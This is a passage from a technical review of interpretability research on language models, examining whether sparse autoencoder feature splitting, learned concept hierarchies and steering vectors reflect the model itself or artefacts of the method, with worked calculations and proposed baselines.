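*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this with points on a circle. SAEs with an L1 penalty slightly reduced their loss by "tiling" the circle with more latents, each active on a smaller arc. A calculation shows why the gain is small. If n evenly spaced latents rebuild every point perfectly and as cheaply as possible, each point uses its two nearest latents, and the average penalty is

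tan(π/n) / (π/n).

This gives 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 16. A real encoder can only approximate this solution. Each additional latent lowers the penalty a little, so the penalty always favors more splitting, even though the circle stays the same.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar tiling in Llama 3.1 8B, where each latent responds to a limited region of a manifold. The shape of the regions depends on the kind of SAE. Top-K SAEs tend to separate points by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty separate them along straight lines. This suggests that the boundaries come at least partly from the dictionary, even though the manifold comes from the model.

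One remedy for splitting is to let a block of several latents represent a whole manifold, much like the groups that Dalili and Mahdavi used to reduce absorption. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that manifolds still split, though less often, and almost always between exactly two blocks. In its artificial data, two blocks began to specialise in the same manifold at about the same time, then settled on nearly perpendicular components of it. This happened even in the smallest dictionary tested, which apparently had only one block per manifold, so spare capacity can't be the only cause of splitting.

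### Evidence that would separate the readings

The three explanations make different predictions about the parts of a split:

| Test | Finer concepts in the model | Arbitrary division | Continuous manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each part on the output | clearly different | nearly the same | changes gradually between neighbours |
| Retraining the SAE from another random start | the same parts return | the divisions move | the manifold returns but the divisions move |
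| Difference between the parts, compared with random divisions of the same examples | larger | about the same | larger, with no natural boundary |

Effects on the output are the most informative, because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues found that the base64 latents for letters and digits promoted largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent promoted further digits much less. They attribute this to tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The model had learned this pattern, so the division between letters and digits is not just a product of the dictionary. They found a similar difference among latents for "the" in mathematical writing. A general latent promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a more specific one for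 machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

Evidence on the stability of SAE latents is mixed. In GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only 30 per cent of latents were shared when the SAEs had 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. The studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so the gap has several possible causes, but when only 30 per cent are shared, a researcher should not treat the latents from a single run as the model's own features. Even a stable split may not describe the model. A split between uppercase and lowercase L would probably return in every run because the tokens differ, even if the model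 made no use of the difference.

To compare the children with random divisions, a researcher would split the parent's examples at random into groups of the same sizes as the children, then compare the groups' average activations. Random halves of a large set have almost the same average, so children that differ only in which examples they cover should look no different from these groups. Bricken and colleagues ran a related control by training an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, and others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. An SAE can therefore divide a context into pieces without a trained model, but few of the divisions from the shuffled copy made sense to the researchers.

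By these standards, the evidence is good for the base64 latents but much weaker for the eleven San Francisco latents. The San Francisco latents point in similar directions and each is more specific than the original, but all three explanations predict this.

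## Do the hierarchies found in dictionaries exceed chance

Some researchers look beyond the splitting of single latents and search a dictionary for a whole hierarchy of pairs in which one latent seems to be the parent of the other. Others design SAEs to contain such pairs. Both approaches need a baseline, because latents with unrelated meanings can pass the usual test for parent and child, and a training rule can force the result that a researcher later measures.

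### How a latent qualifies as a parent

The usual test is activation coverage, which applies the definition of entailment to firing:

coverage = inputs on which both latents fire / inputs on which the child fires.

A pair of latents passes if its coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires, exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. The coverage expected by chance is the parent's own firing rate. A latent that fires on 20 per cent of all tokens has an average coverage of 0.2 for unrelated latents, and one that fired on 95 per cent would count as the parent of nearly every other latent. The test can also miss real parents. After full absorption, the "starts with S" latent never fires on "short", so its coverage of the "short" latent is 0.

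Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe two false parents in GPT-2 Small. One latent fired on 20 per cent of tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents counted as its children. Its frequency alone would give a coverage of about 0.2. The likelier cause is the SAE's design, which lets a child fire only when its assigned parent does and tends to assign more children to latents that fire often.

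The other false parent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It had three children by the coverage measure. Two were special cases of time, but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent was only weakly active. The third was included because coverage counts any activity above zero equally, however weak.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and treat its weights as the direction of the child's concept. The pair's score is the smaller of this direction's cosine similarities with the child's decoder and the parent's decoder. The politics latent fails as a child of the time latent because the time latent's decoder is not very similar to the politics direction. Coverage is still needed to reject a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly"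 and matched the direction for "Monday" better than the time latent did.

An arbitrary parent could pass both conditions. For example, a latent that fired on all five unrelated categories in the "grab bag", with the average of their directions as its decoder, would have a coverage of 1 for each and a cosine of about 0.45 with each. Passing both conditions therefore does not show that the parent means anything beyond the list of its children.

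### Designs that build in a hierarchy

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. In their 65,536-latent SAE, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at every size.

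The toy example of absorption shows why this helps. The activation for "short" is p + c, where p stands for "starts with S". Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child. The error at that size is |c|² = 1 if the parent latent fires and |p + c|² = 2 if it doesn't. Training therefore favors keeping a general latent active even when a more specific one could represent the same information. The design doesn't specify which latent is the parent of which, so researchers still have to find the pairs afterwards.

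Matching-pursuit SAEs choose the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what remains. Ideally, they choose a general latent first and then more specific ones that refine it.

Expert-based designs fix the pairs in advance. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) attaches to each latent of a main SAE a small SAE whose latents can fire only when that main latent does. The design follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what is specific to corgis. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a later version that keeps the few strongest main latents and then the few strongest latents under each.

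Tree SAE applies the same rule within one dictionary of two or four layers. During training, it periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, a parent-child pair passed if the decoder directions of both latents were among the five, out of about 24,600, that best matched the child's concept. Tree SAEs had more passing pairs than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or Top-K SAEs. A random latent would be in the top five about once in 5,000 tries, so these matches are not accidental. However, Tree SAE has an advantage because its loss was designed to satisfy this condition.

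All these designs leave the meanings of the parents and children to be discovered, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, start from a given taxonomy. One of their taxonomies has 18 kinds of animal, six intermediate groups and two top-level groups. They stack three SAEs, one per level, and reserve a latent for each concept. Only the lowest level has labels. To train each higher level, they add up the probabilities of the concepts under each general concept and use the general concept with the largest total as the target. If the lowest SAE gives "cow" most of the probability, the target for the next level is "mammal".

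| Design | How the pairs arise | Does training make the parent fire with the child? |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | researchers find them afterwards | encourages it |
| Matching pursuit | researchers find them afterwards | no |
| Expert-based | the design fixes them | yes |
| Tree SAE | training assigns and reassigns them | yes |
| TaxoSAE | a given taxonomy supplies them | yes, as a target |

TaxoSAE's "mammal" latent fires on questions about cows because the researchers trained it to. Concepts left out of that training are a better test. When the training included "honeybee" but not "beetle", questions about beetles still activated the "insect" latent. Accuracy on such omitted concepts was up to 37.9 percentage points above the baselines. For this to work, the model must have represented beetles somewhat like other insects. But Guo and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model, GPT-2 Small,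 on questions about which concept falls under which, so it may have learned this hierarchy from those questions rather than from ordinary text.

### Absorption scores by design

On SAEBench's first-letter task, the Matryoshka SAE has by far the best absorption score:

| Design | Model | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma-2-2B, 40 active latents | 0.05 |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, 40 active latents | 0.49 |
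| P-annealing | Gemma-2-2B | consistently lower than Gated |
| ReLU | Gemma-2-2B | highest of seven designs |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 Small | similar to Matryoshka |
| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 Small | much higher than Top-K |

The figures for Matryoshka and BatchTopK come from Bussmann and colleagues, who trained both on the same data in the same order, so the difference is credible. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 against 72 per cent) and took about 50 per cent longer to train. The P-annealing and ReLU rankings are from Karvonen and colleagues. The GPT-2 results are from Cao and colleagues and are less reliable because the model is small.

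Absorption scores from different papers may not be comparable. Karvonen and colleagues list settings under which any latent with a positive component along the letter's direction can count as absorbing, without the 40 per cent minimum that *AbsTopK* describes. With those settings, small accidental alignments add to the score, so an SAE without any absorption could score above zero.

A low score means that the general latent keeps firing on specific cases. Matryoshka training rewards this, so the score shows that the remedy works, not that the model organises letters or animals in a hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues also report large advantages for Matryoshka SAEs on two tests of whether latents isolate single concepts, but Chanin's audit advises researchers to stop using both tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that Matryoshka SAEs still lead on another such test,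 which passed the audit.

The benchmarks are also too noisy to show how many levels a hierarchy should have. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with four different numbers of nested levels, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four versions, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test with seven requirements. Each requirement has a measure that needs no human labels, and the paper reports chance values for four of the measures.

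| Requirement | Measure | Chance value |
|---|---|---|
| A latent has a coherent meaning | similarity of the images on which it fires | similarity of random images |
| The child is more specific than the parent | share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike | 0.5 |
| Siblings are related | similarity of the images that activate them most | average for all latents in the SAE |
| The parent fires when the child does | activation coverage | none given |
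| The parent fires at least as strongly as the child | share of inputs on which both fire | 0.5 |
| The parent often appears with a child | share of the parent's firings | none given |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | rank correlation | none given |

They trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents, on image representations from CLIP (trained on images with captions), DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and Gemma-4 E2B. For every design except the expert-based one, which has a fixed hierarchy, they linked two latents if a weighted version of coverage reached 0.9. They then measured the pairs on separate images. Because the links were chosen using coverage, it is high by construction, but the other measures could have come out badly.

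The size and depth of the hierarchy depended heavily on the SAE. These are the results for CLIP:

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Fixed groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
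| Expert-based | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six SAEs received the same CLIP representations, so differences in the number of levels or parents reflect the dictionary more than CLIP. The matching pursuit SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the six but yielded no hierarchy. This does not mean that CLIP lacks one, because once this SAE subtracts one latent's contribution, similar latents have little left to match and rarely fire together.

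The expert-based SAE has the opposite problem. Its children always fire with their parents, but almost none were more specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning. In one example, the parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either. In the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, designed by Bussmann and colleagues, the child was more specific in only about half the pairs, as chance would predict. Preventing absorption evidently does not guarantee a meaningful hierarchy.

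The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels has to rebuild each input from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. It was the only design that regularly produced hierarchies with more than two levels. But about 1,700 of its latents overlapped heavily with a sibling, firing together on more than half of the images that activated either one. Most of this overlap was in the lower levels of the hierarchies, so some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates.

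Even the 0.5 baseline for specificity is probably too low. A parent with a coverage of 0.9 must fire at least 0.9 times as often as its child, and usually much more often. If rare latents tend to respond to images that are more alike, a common latent paired with an unrelated rare one would also look like a proper parent. Random pairs with the same firing rates would be a fairer comparison.

Grandien and colleagues checked the measure on the known hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and found that the child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94 per cent of pairs. This confirms that real hierarchies score well, but arbitrary ones might too. A category combining teapots, tigers and trains would contain more varied images than any of the three alone, so each would count as more specific than the combined category.

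### Soft absorption

In the same study, Grandien and colleagues identified a milder form of absorption, which they call soft absorption. The parent and child both fire, but the parent becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. Coverage measures only whether the parent is active, so it cannot detect soft absorption.

To measure soft absorption, they correlated each parent's strength with that of its strongest child, using only inputs on which at least one child was active. The average correlation was positive for every SAE that produced a hierarchy, but each SAE also had many parents with a negative correlation. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption.

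A negative correlation does not always indicate an error. In one hierarchy, "egg" was a child of "chicken". A close-up of an egg may be strong evidence for "egg" and weak evidence for "chicken", so even a faithful SAE could show the parent weakening as the child strengthens. To tell whether the SAE is in error, researchers would need to measure how strongly the image model itself represents the parent, for example with a probe.

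### When children collapse into their parent

*HiPACE* derives the sparsity penalty at which an SAE should stop representing the members of a family separately. Its model has a parent direction v and gives each child a direction of its own, rᵢ. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The vector for child i is v + αrᵢ, where α sets how much the children differ. Each child is present independently with a fixed probability. If k children are present, the activation is

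x = kv + α × (sum of their rᵢ).

The cost of a representation is its squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent. With one latent per child, the error is zero and the cost is λk. With only a parent latent, the penalty is λ, but the missing details add an error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when λ + α²k < λk, which gives the threshold

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

Suppose that apple, banana and pear are all present and α = 0.5. The threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. With a penalty of 0.3, the loss is 0.9 for three child latents and 1.05 for the parent, so the SAE should keep the three fruits separate. With a penalty of 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so a single "fruit" latent has the lower loss.

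*HiPACE* calls this collapse "parent absorption", but it is nearly the reverse of the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described, because the specific latents disappear and the general one remains. With some added assumptions, *HiPACE* predicts that Matryoshka SAE training lowers the threshold to α², or 0.25 in the example, which makes the specific latents more likely to disappear. This is compatible with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that the same training reduces absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense.

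The theory also explains little about children that exclude one another. If only one child is present, using its own latent adds λ to the loss and using the parent latent adds λ + α², so the parent never gives a lower loss. Collapse requires several siblings in the same activation, as in a text about a fruit salad, whereas a single word such as "apple" names only one.

In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 6 per cent in all 30 settings. That mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulations compared the same two quantities as the formula. Trained Top-K SAEs are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings.

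### The 1/K baseline

The researchers preregistered the measure and success criterion for a test on a real model. They took 50 WordNet families, each with 4 to 10 children, and ran the children's names through an SAE trained on the language model Pythia-160m. For each family, they recorded the strongest latent on each word and calculated the share of words that had the most common one. A high share would suggest that the children had collapsed into one latent. Families with a higher predicted threshold should collapse less, so the researchers required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and share. The measured correlation was +0.41, in the opposite direction from the prediction.

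Family size explains most of this failure. If every child in a family of K has a different strongest latent, each latent is strongest for 1/K of the words, so a family of 4 scores 0.25 without any collapse and a family of 10 scores 0.10. The predicted threshold also depended on family size, because the researchers used K in place of the number of children present. The factor K/(K − 1) falls from 1.33 for 4 children to 1.11 for 10. Both the score and the threshold are higher for small families, which creates a positive correlation whatever the SAE has learned. When the researchers subtracted 1/K from the scores, the correlations fell to nearly zero.

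They then developed a different measure, the gap. For each family, they estimated a parent direction and child directions from the model's activations, and scored how well the SAE's decoder directions matched each. The gap is the parent's score minus the children's average score. They chose the details of the measure using one set of families and fixed them before testing new ones. On the new families, the correlation between the gap and the predicted threshold, controlling for family size, was −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11.

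### What the randomised siblings leave out

To check that these correlations depended on real families, the researchers replaced each family's children with children from other families, keeping the number of children the same where possible. None of 500 random versions matched either held-out correlation (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws), so family size and arbitrary grouping do not explain the result.

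However, the random families differed from the real ones in more than hierarchy. *HiPACE* lists four properties that the test did not jointly match: word frequency, decoder vector length, depth in WordNet, and similarity between the words. Real siblings also tend to appear in similar contexts. If co-occurrence makes their activations similar, shuffling the siblings removes that similarity along with the hierarchy.

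The measure may also have a problem because the scatter of a family's activations around their shared direction could affect both sides of the correlation. Once family size is held constant, the predicted threshold depends mainly on this scatter, and the gap uses directions estimated from activations of the same words. Random families probably all scatter widely, so there would be less variation among them and a correlation would be harder to detect. Repeating the measurement with random decoder directions would show how much of the correlation depends on the trained SAE.

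In an intervention experiment, adding the parent direction to the layer 6 activations raised the parent category's score by a median of 0.052, while random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child direction raised the score by the same amount, so the model's output responds to something the parent and its children share. The experiment does not show that the parent has its own direction.

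### Hierarchy that training did not force

The best evidence that a hierarchy comes from the model is a pattern that the SAE's training neither required nor rewarded. Grandien and colleagues' Top-K SAEs come closest to providing this, because their training includes no hierarchy. About a third of their latents on CLIP still formed parent–child groups in which children tended to be more specific than their parents and siblings resembled one another. This is moderately good evidence of structure in CLIP, and it would be stronger with baselines matched for firing rate and the same analysis on an untrained image model.

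Perfect coverage in expert-based and Tree SAEs results from their design, as does the agreement between levels in TaxoSAE. The "beetle" result is evidence about the model, but that model had been trained on the taxonomy. Matryoshka's low absorption is ambiguous because a general latent that fires reliably could reflect either a concept the model uses or a loss that rewards general latents. *HiPACE*'s correlations across WordNet families are also ambiguous because they could come from the way related words cluster in text.

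Structure that comes from the model need not follow definitions. One hierarchy from CLIP has a parent latent for "pool", with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards as its children. Grandien and colleagues attribute this group to CLIP's training on captions, where the same word describes very different images. The group probably reflects something CLIP learned, but no definition puts the three under one concept.

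## Can interventions separate concepts that overlap

Firing patterns and angles can show that two concepts are related, but not whether one can change without the other. Steering tests this more directly: researchers push a running model towards one concept and measure what happens to the other. If a push towards "dog" also makes the model write more about leashes, the model may not represent the two separately. When one concept entails the other, however, such a side effect may be correct. A model steered to write more about mammals should also write more about animals, because every mammal is an animal.

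### What steering ought to change

The thousand-word list contains 250 animals, including 50 mammals and 50 birds, so the expected effects of steering can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model picks words from the list at random, and steering changes how often it picks words that fall under the steered concept, but not the proportions among those words or among the rest.

| Concept steered | Concept measured | Share before | After steering fully towards | After steering fully away |
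|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | animal | 25% | 100% | 21% |
| animal | mammal | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| animal | non-animal | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| mammal | bird | 5% | 0% | 5.3% |

Concepts such as dog and leash are correlated, but neither entails the other. Steering a model towards "dog" may add some leashes to its output because texts about dogs mention them. Because a dog can be without a leash, a researcher can ask for a story about a stray and check whether the steered model still adds one. The same check is impossible for "mammal" and "animal" because every mammal is an animal.

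Being a mammal entails being an animal, but not the reverse, and the effects in the table are asymmetric in the same way. Steering away from "animal" removes every mammal, while steering away from "mammal" only lowers the share of animals from 25 to 21 per cent. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference.

Some steering experiments also cannot separate overlapping concepts. Park and colleagues' intervention on Gemma's last layer only measured the angles between the vectors a second time. HiPACE measured the output instead and found that child directions raised the parent's score, but this result fits both entailment and a single direction shared by parent and child.

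### Validity and plausibility

Some concepts overlap inside a network although logic keeps them apart. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten language models on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They called a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. All four combinations exist, and Qwen2.5-32B did much worse on the two where validity and plausibility disagree:

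| Argument | Valid | Plausible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | yes | yes | 100% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | yes | no | 61% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | no | yes | 68% |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | no | no | 98% |

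The content effect measures this bias as the average gain in accuracy when plausibility agrees with validity. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that plausibility fully determines the model's answers. The effect was 0.348 here, but fell to 0.096 when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means vector for each concept from the last token before the answer. In the late layers, where these vectors reliably controlled the answers, the validity and plausibility vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. The vectors for two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is more general than another, had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector.

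Steering also carried over from one concept to the other. In nearly every model, the plausibility vector flipped more than three quarters of the validity judgements in at least one layer, and the validity vector did the same to plausibility judgements. Some of this follows from the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Adding the validity vector moves the average "invalid" case to the average "valid" case, and the boundary lies roughly halfway between them. A plausibility vector of the same length with a cosine above 0.5 moves the case more than half that distance in the validity direction, which is enough to flip the answer. The experiment also shows that the model's answers depend on whatever the two vectors share.

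The method might explain the overlap, although logic cannot. The researchers grouped the syllogisms by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. The accuracies in the table imply that Qwen2.5-32B called about 58 per cent of the arguments with plausible conclusions valid, and 29 per cent of the others. Its answers therefore correlated with plausibility at about 0.30, although the correct labels were almost uncorrelated with it. If the model had two perpendicular directions of equal length, this grouping alone would produce a cosine of about 0.29. But step-by-step reasoning removed most of the correlation between answers and plausibility without significantly changing the cosines, so the grouping is probably not the main cause.

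A more serious concern is that the vectors for the two tasks may be similar because the answer words are close in meaning. All the prompts asked for "valid" or "invalid" in one task and "true" or "false" in the other, and in everyday English "valid" and "true" are near-synonyms. The vectors also worked only in late layers, where a model is preparing its next word. The control tasks show that not every two-way question gives similar vectors, but their answers, such as "harmless" and "hypernym", are not close in meaning to "valid". Asking for A or B instead, with the meanings of the letters swapped at random, would test this explanation.

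Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, higher cosines between the two vectors were associated with larger content effects (p = 0.017). Either could influence the other, since a biased model's answers also affect the grouping in a way that makes the two vectors more similar.

To reduce the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 and accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper also reports that Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.54 to 96.70 per cent, but the second number is identical to its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning in the main results, so it may be a copying error. The researchers chose the layer using these same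 two measures, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

The added vector mostly marks which task the model is doing, so it may clarify the question rather than separate two concepts. Still, adding it made the model's judgements of validity nearly independent of plausibility. No correct intervention could make judgements about "mammal" independent of judgements about "animal", because every mammal is an animal. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap between validity and plausibility comes from training text, where valid arguments usually also have true premises. If so, the overlap is another product of co-occurrence.

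### Separate to probes, joined under steering

Intervening on one concept often affects others, even when the concepts are logically independent and a probe for one doesn't predict the others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The labels can occur in any combination. For example, a sentence about science can be positive or negative, and active or passive. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a probe for one concept performed at chance on the others. Most SAE latents also predicted only one concept, although predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten latents.

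The researchers then steered the latent that correlated best with each label, such as "past tense" or "science", by setting it to five times its highest activation. They measured the effects with probes on the model's final layer and computed

selectivity = size of the intended change / total size of the changes in the other concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 for ReLU SAEs in Gemma to 0.84 for Top-K SAEs in Pythia, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. But that total covers seven to nine labels, so a score of 0.25 means each label moved, on average, roughly half as much as the target.

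Raising the correlation between two labels in the SAEs' training data from 0.1 to 0.9 left the pattern of side effects much the same, so correlated examples are not the main cause. The main cause may be the strength of the intervention, because five times the highest activation is far outside a latent's normal range. Intervening on a random latent with equal strength would show how much of the disturbance would occur whichever latent was changed.

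Labels that exclude each other, such as past and present, moved in opposite directions, as logic requires. The probes partly guarantee this result, because they divide a total probability of 1 among each concept's labels. A higher probability for "past" therefore means a lower one for "present", whatever the model represents.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Such additivity does not show that two concepts are separate. Each latent on its own still affected several concepts, and any two vectors can add in this way, including a pair with a cosine of 0.6.

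Studies of entailed concepts can use steering's side effects on unrelated concepts as a baseline. If steering towards "mammal" raises "animal", the rise is evidence that the model represents the entailment only if it exceeds the change that equally strong steering causes in unrelated concepts such as tense.

### Maps of many concepts

Some studies compare many concept vectors and interpret the angles between them. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories about each side, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories. In Qwen3-8B, the warmth vector had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy (against indifference) and 0.850 with care (against harm). The warmth vector's median cosine with the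 other 1,035 vectors was 0.163.

The similarity of 0.943 between the empathy and warmth vectors most likely arises because the two concepts are near-synonyms. A story about an empathetic character would usually also serve as a story about a warm one, so the two sets of stories overlap in meaning even though they have no texts in common. The definitions do not require this similarity, since someone can understand another person's pain and remain cold.

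Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether neighbouring vectors are noisy copies of each other. Vectors from two halves of a concept's stories typically had a cosine above 0.99, so warmth and empathy differ by more than sampling noise. In a stricter comparison, they estimated each concept separately from each story-writing model's texts, and the two vectors had a median cosine of only 0.870 in the same layer. The warmth and empathy vectors are more similar than that. Stories about warmth written from two differently worded descriptions would show how similar two vectors for one concept normally are.

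The median of 0.163 also depends on which side of each pair is named first. Listing a pair as "coldness and warmth" would reverse its vector and the sign of all its cosines. The strongest pattern in the map, which accounts for 24 per cent of the total squared length, runs roughly from good to bad, so pairs that name the good side first tend to have positive cosines with one another. A separate direction estimated from product reviews partly aligned with this pattern, so the pattern is not just a result of naming order.

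The map contains families of related concepts with average cosines of 0.38 to 0.76, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. The random sets are too easy a baseline, because a clustering algorithm chose the families for their high cosines. Concepts within each family were also similar to each other in Llama and Gemma, and a concept's similarities to all the others had a median rank correlation of 0.987 between models. But all three models processed the same stories. A map made from word counts in those stories would show how much of the agreement comes from the text.

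The researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs with neutral nouns, and eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original. This suggests that a vector rarely depends on a few words, but the word replacement does not test whether the stories for two concepts describe the same behaviour. Their steering experiments scored each vector only on its own concept, so they do not show whether the warmth vector can raise warmth without raising empathy.

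In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran stronger baselines on a smaller set of concepts: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which one psychological theory treats as the foundations of morality. For each of the six, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on OLMo-2 1B to tell moral sentences from neutral ones with similar length, structure and topic.

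| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| six moral foundations | separate set for each | 0.26 |
| six moral foundations, before training the model | separate set for each | 0.06 |
| six unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic | separate set for each | 0.013 |
| six unrelated concepts | one set for all | 0.53 |

The last row shows how much shared examples can contribute. If two concepts use the same neutral sentences, both difference vectors are computed by subtracting the same average. If this average and the averages for the two concepts have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the difference vectors is exactly 0.5, even if the concepts have nothing in common.

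The moral vectors do not have this problem, and their examples do not overlap, so set inclusion cannot explain their average cosine of 0.26. But the six foundations are all moral concerns by definition, while the unrelated concepts do not share a category. Six concepts from another category, such as kinds of food, might also average 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a different missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, because moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged.

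A replication with published moral scenarios found average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 between the directions for six moral foundations in OLMo-2 7B. These cosines add little evidence that the foundations are related, because the replication compared all six with one shared neutral set, and the same setup gave unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.53. The study also removed and amplified the moral directions, but it did not test random directions for comparison, and it describes this causal evidence as preliminary.

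### Subtracting one concept from another

In some cases the analysis itself creates the angles between probe vectors. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They then applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each vector in turn whatever it shares with the earlier ones. Afterwards, no two vectors had an absolute cosine above 0.069. The paper nonetheless attributes these near-right angles to the model rather than to the correction.

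The procedure would make almost any vectors perpendicular. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but after the subtraction the second vector is (0, 0.8) and the cosine is 0. Only the cosines before the subtraction could support the conclusion, and the paper's main text does not give them. Its interventions do not make up for this omission, because they separate each concept from the model's next word but not from the other concepts.

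Concept erasure uses the same kind of subtraction on activations. To erase a concept, researchers remove the part of every activation that lies along the concept's direction. In Park and colleagues' geometry, with an animal vector of length 3, a mammal vector of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 between them, three words would have these dot products after different removals:

| Direction removed | dog with animal, mammal | trout with animal, mammal | diamond with animal, mammal |
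|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9, 25 | 9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| animal | 0, 16 | 0, −9 | 0, 0 |
| mammal | 0, 0 | 9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| mammal minus animal | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |

Removing "animal" does not remove "mammal", since dogs still stand out along the mammal vector. So if a narrower concept survives the erasure of a broader one, that does not prove that the erasure failed or that the network represents the two independently. But entailment limits how precisely a probe can pick out mammals after the erasure. If nothing in the activations distinguishes animals from other words, any group of words that a probe selects will be about 25 per cent animals, like the whole list, and because every mammal is an animal, at most about 25 per cent of the group can be mammals.

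Removing "mammal" has a worse side effect, because dogs also lose their animal component while trout keep theirs. The remaining "animal" vector detects only animals that are not mammals. Gram–Schmidt would produce the same vector if "mammal" came first. Properly erasing the narrower concept should make dogs look like animals of no particular kind. Removing the difference vector, mammal minus animal, achieves this.

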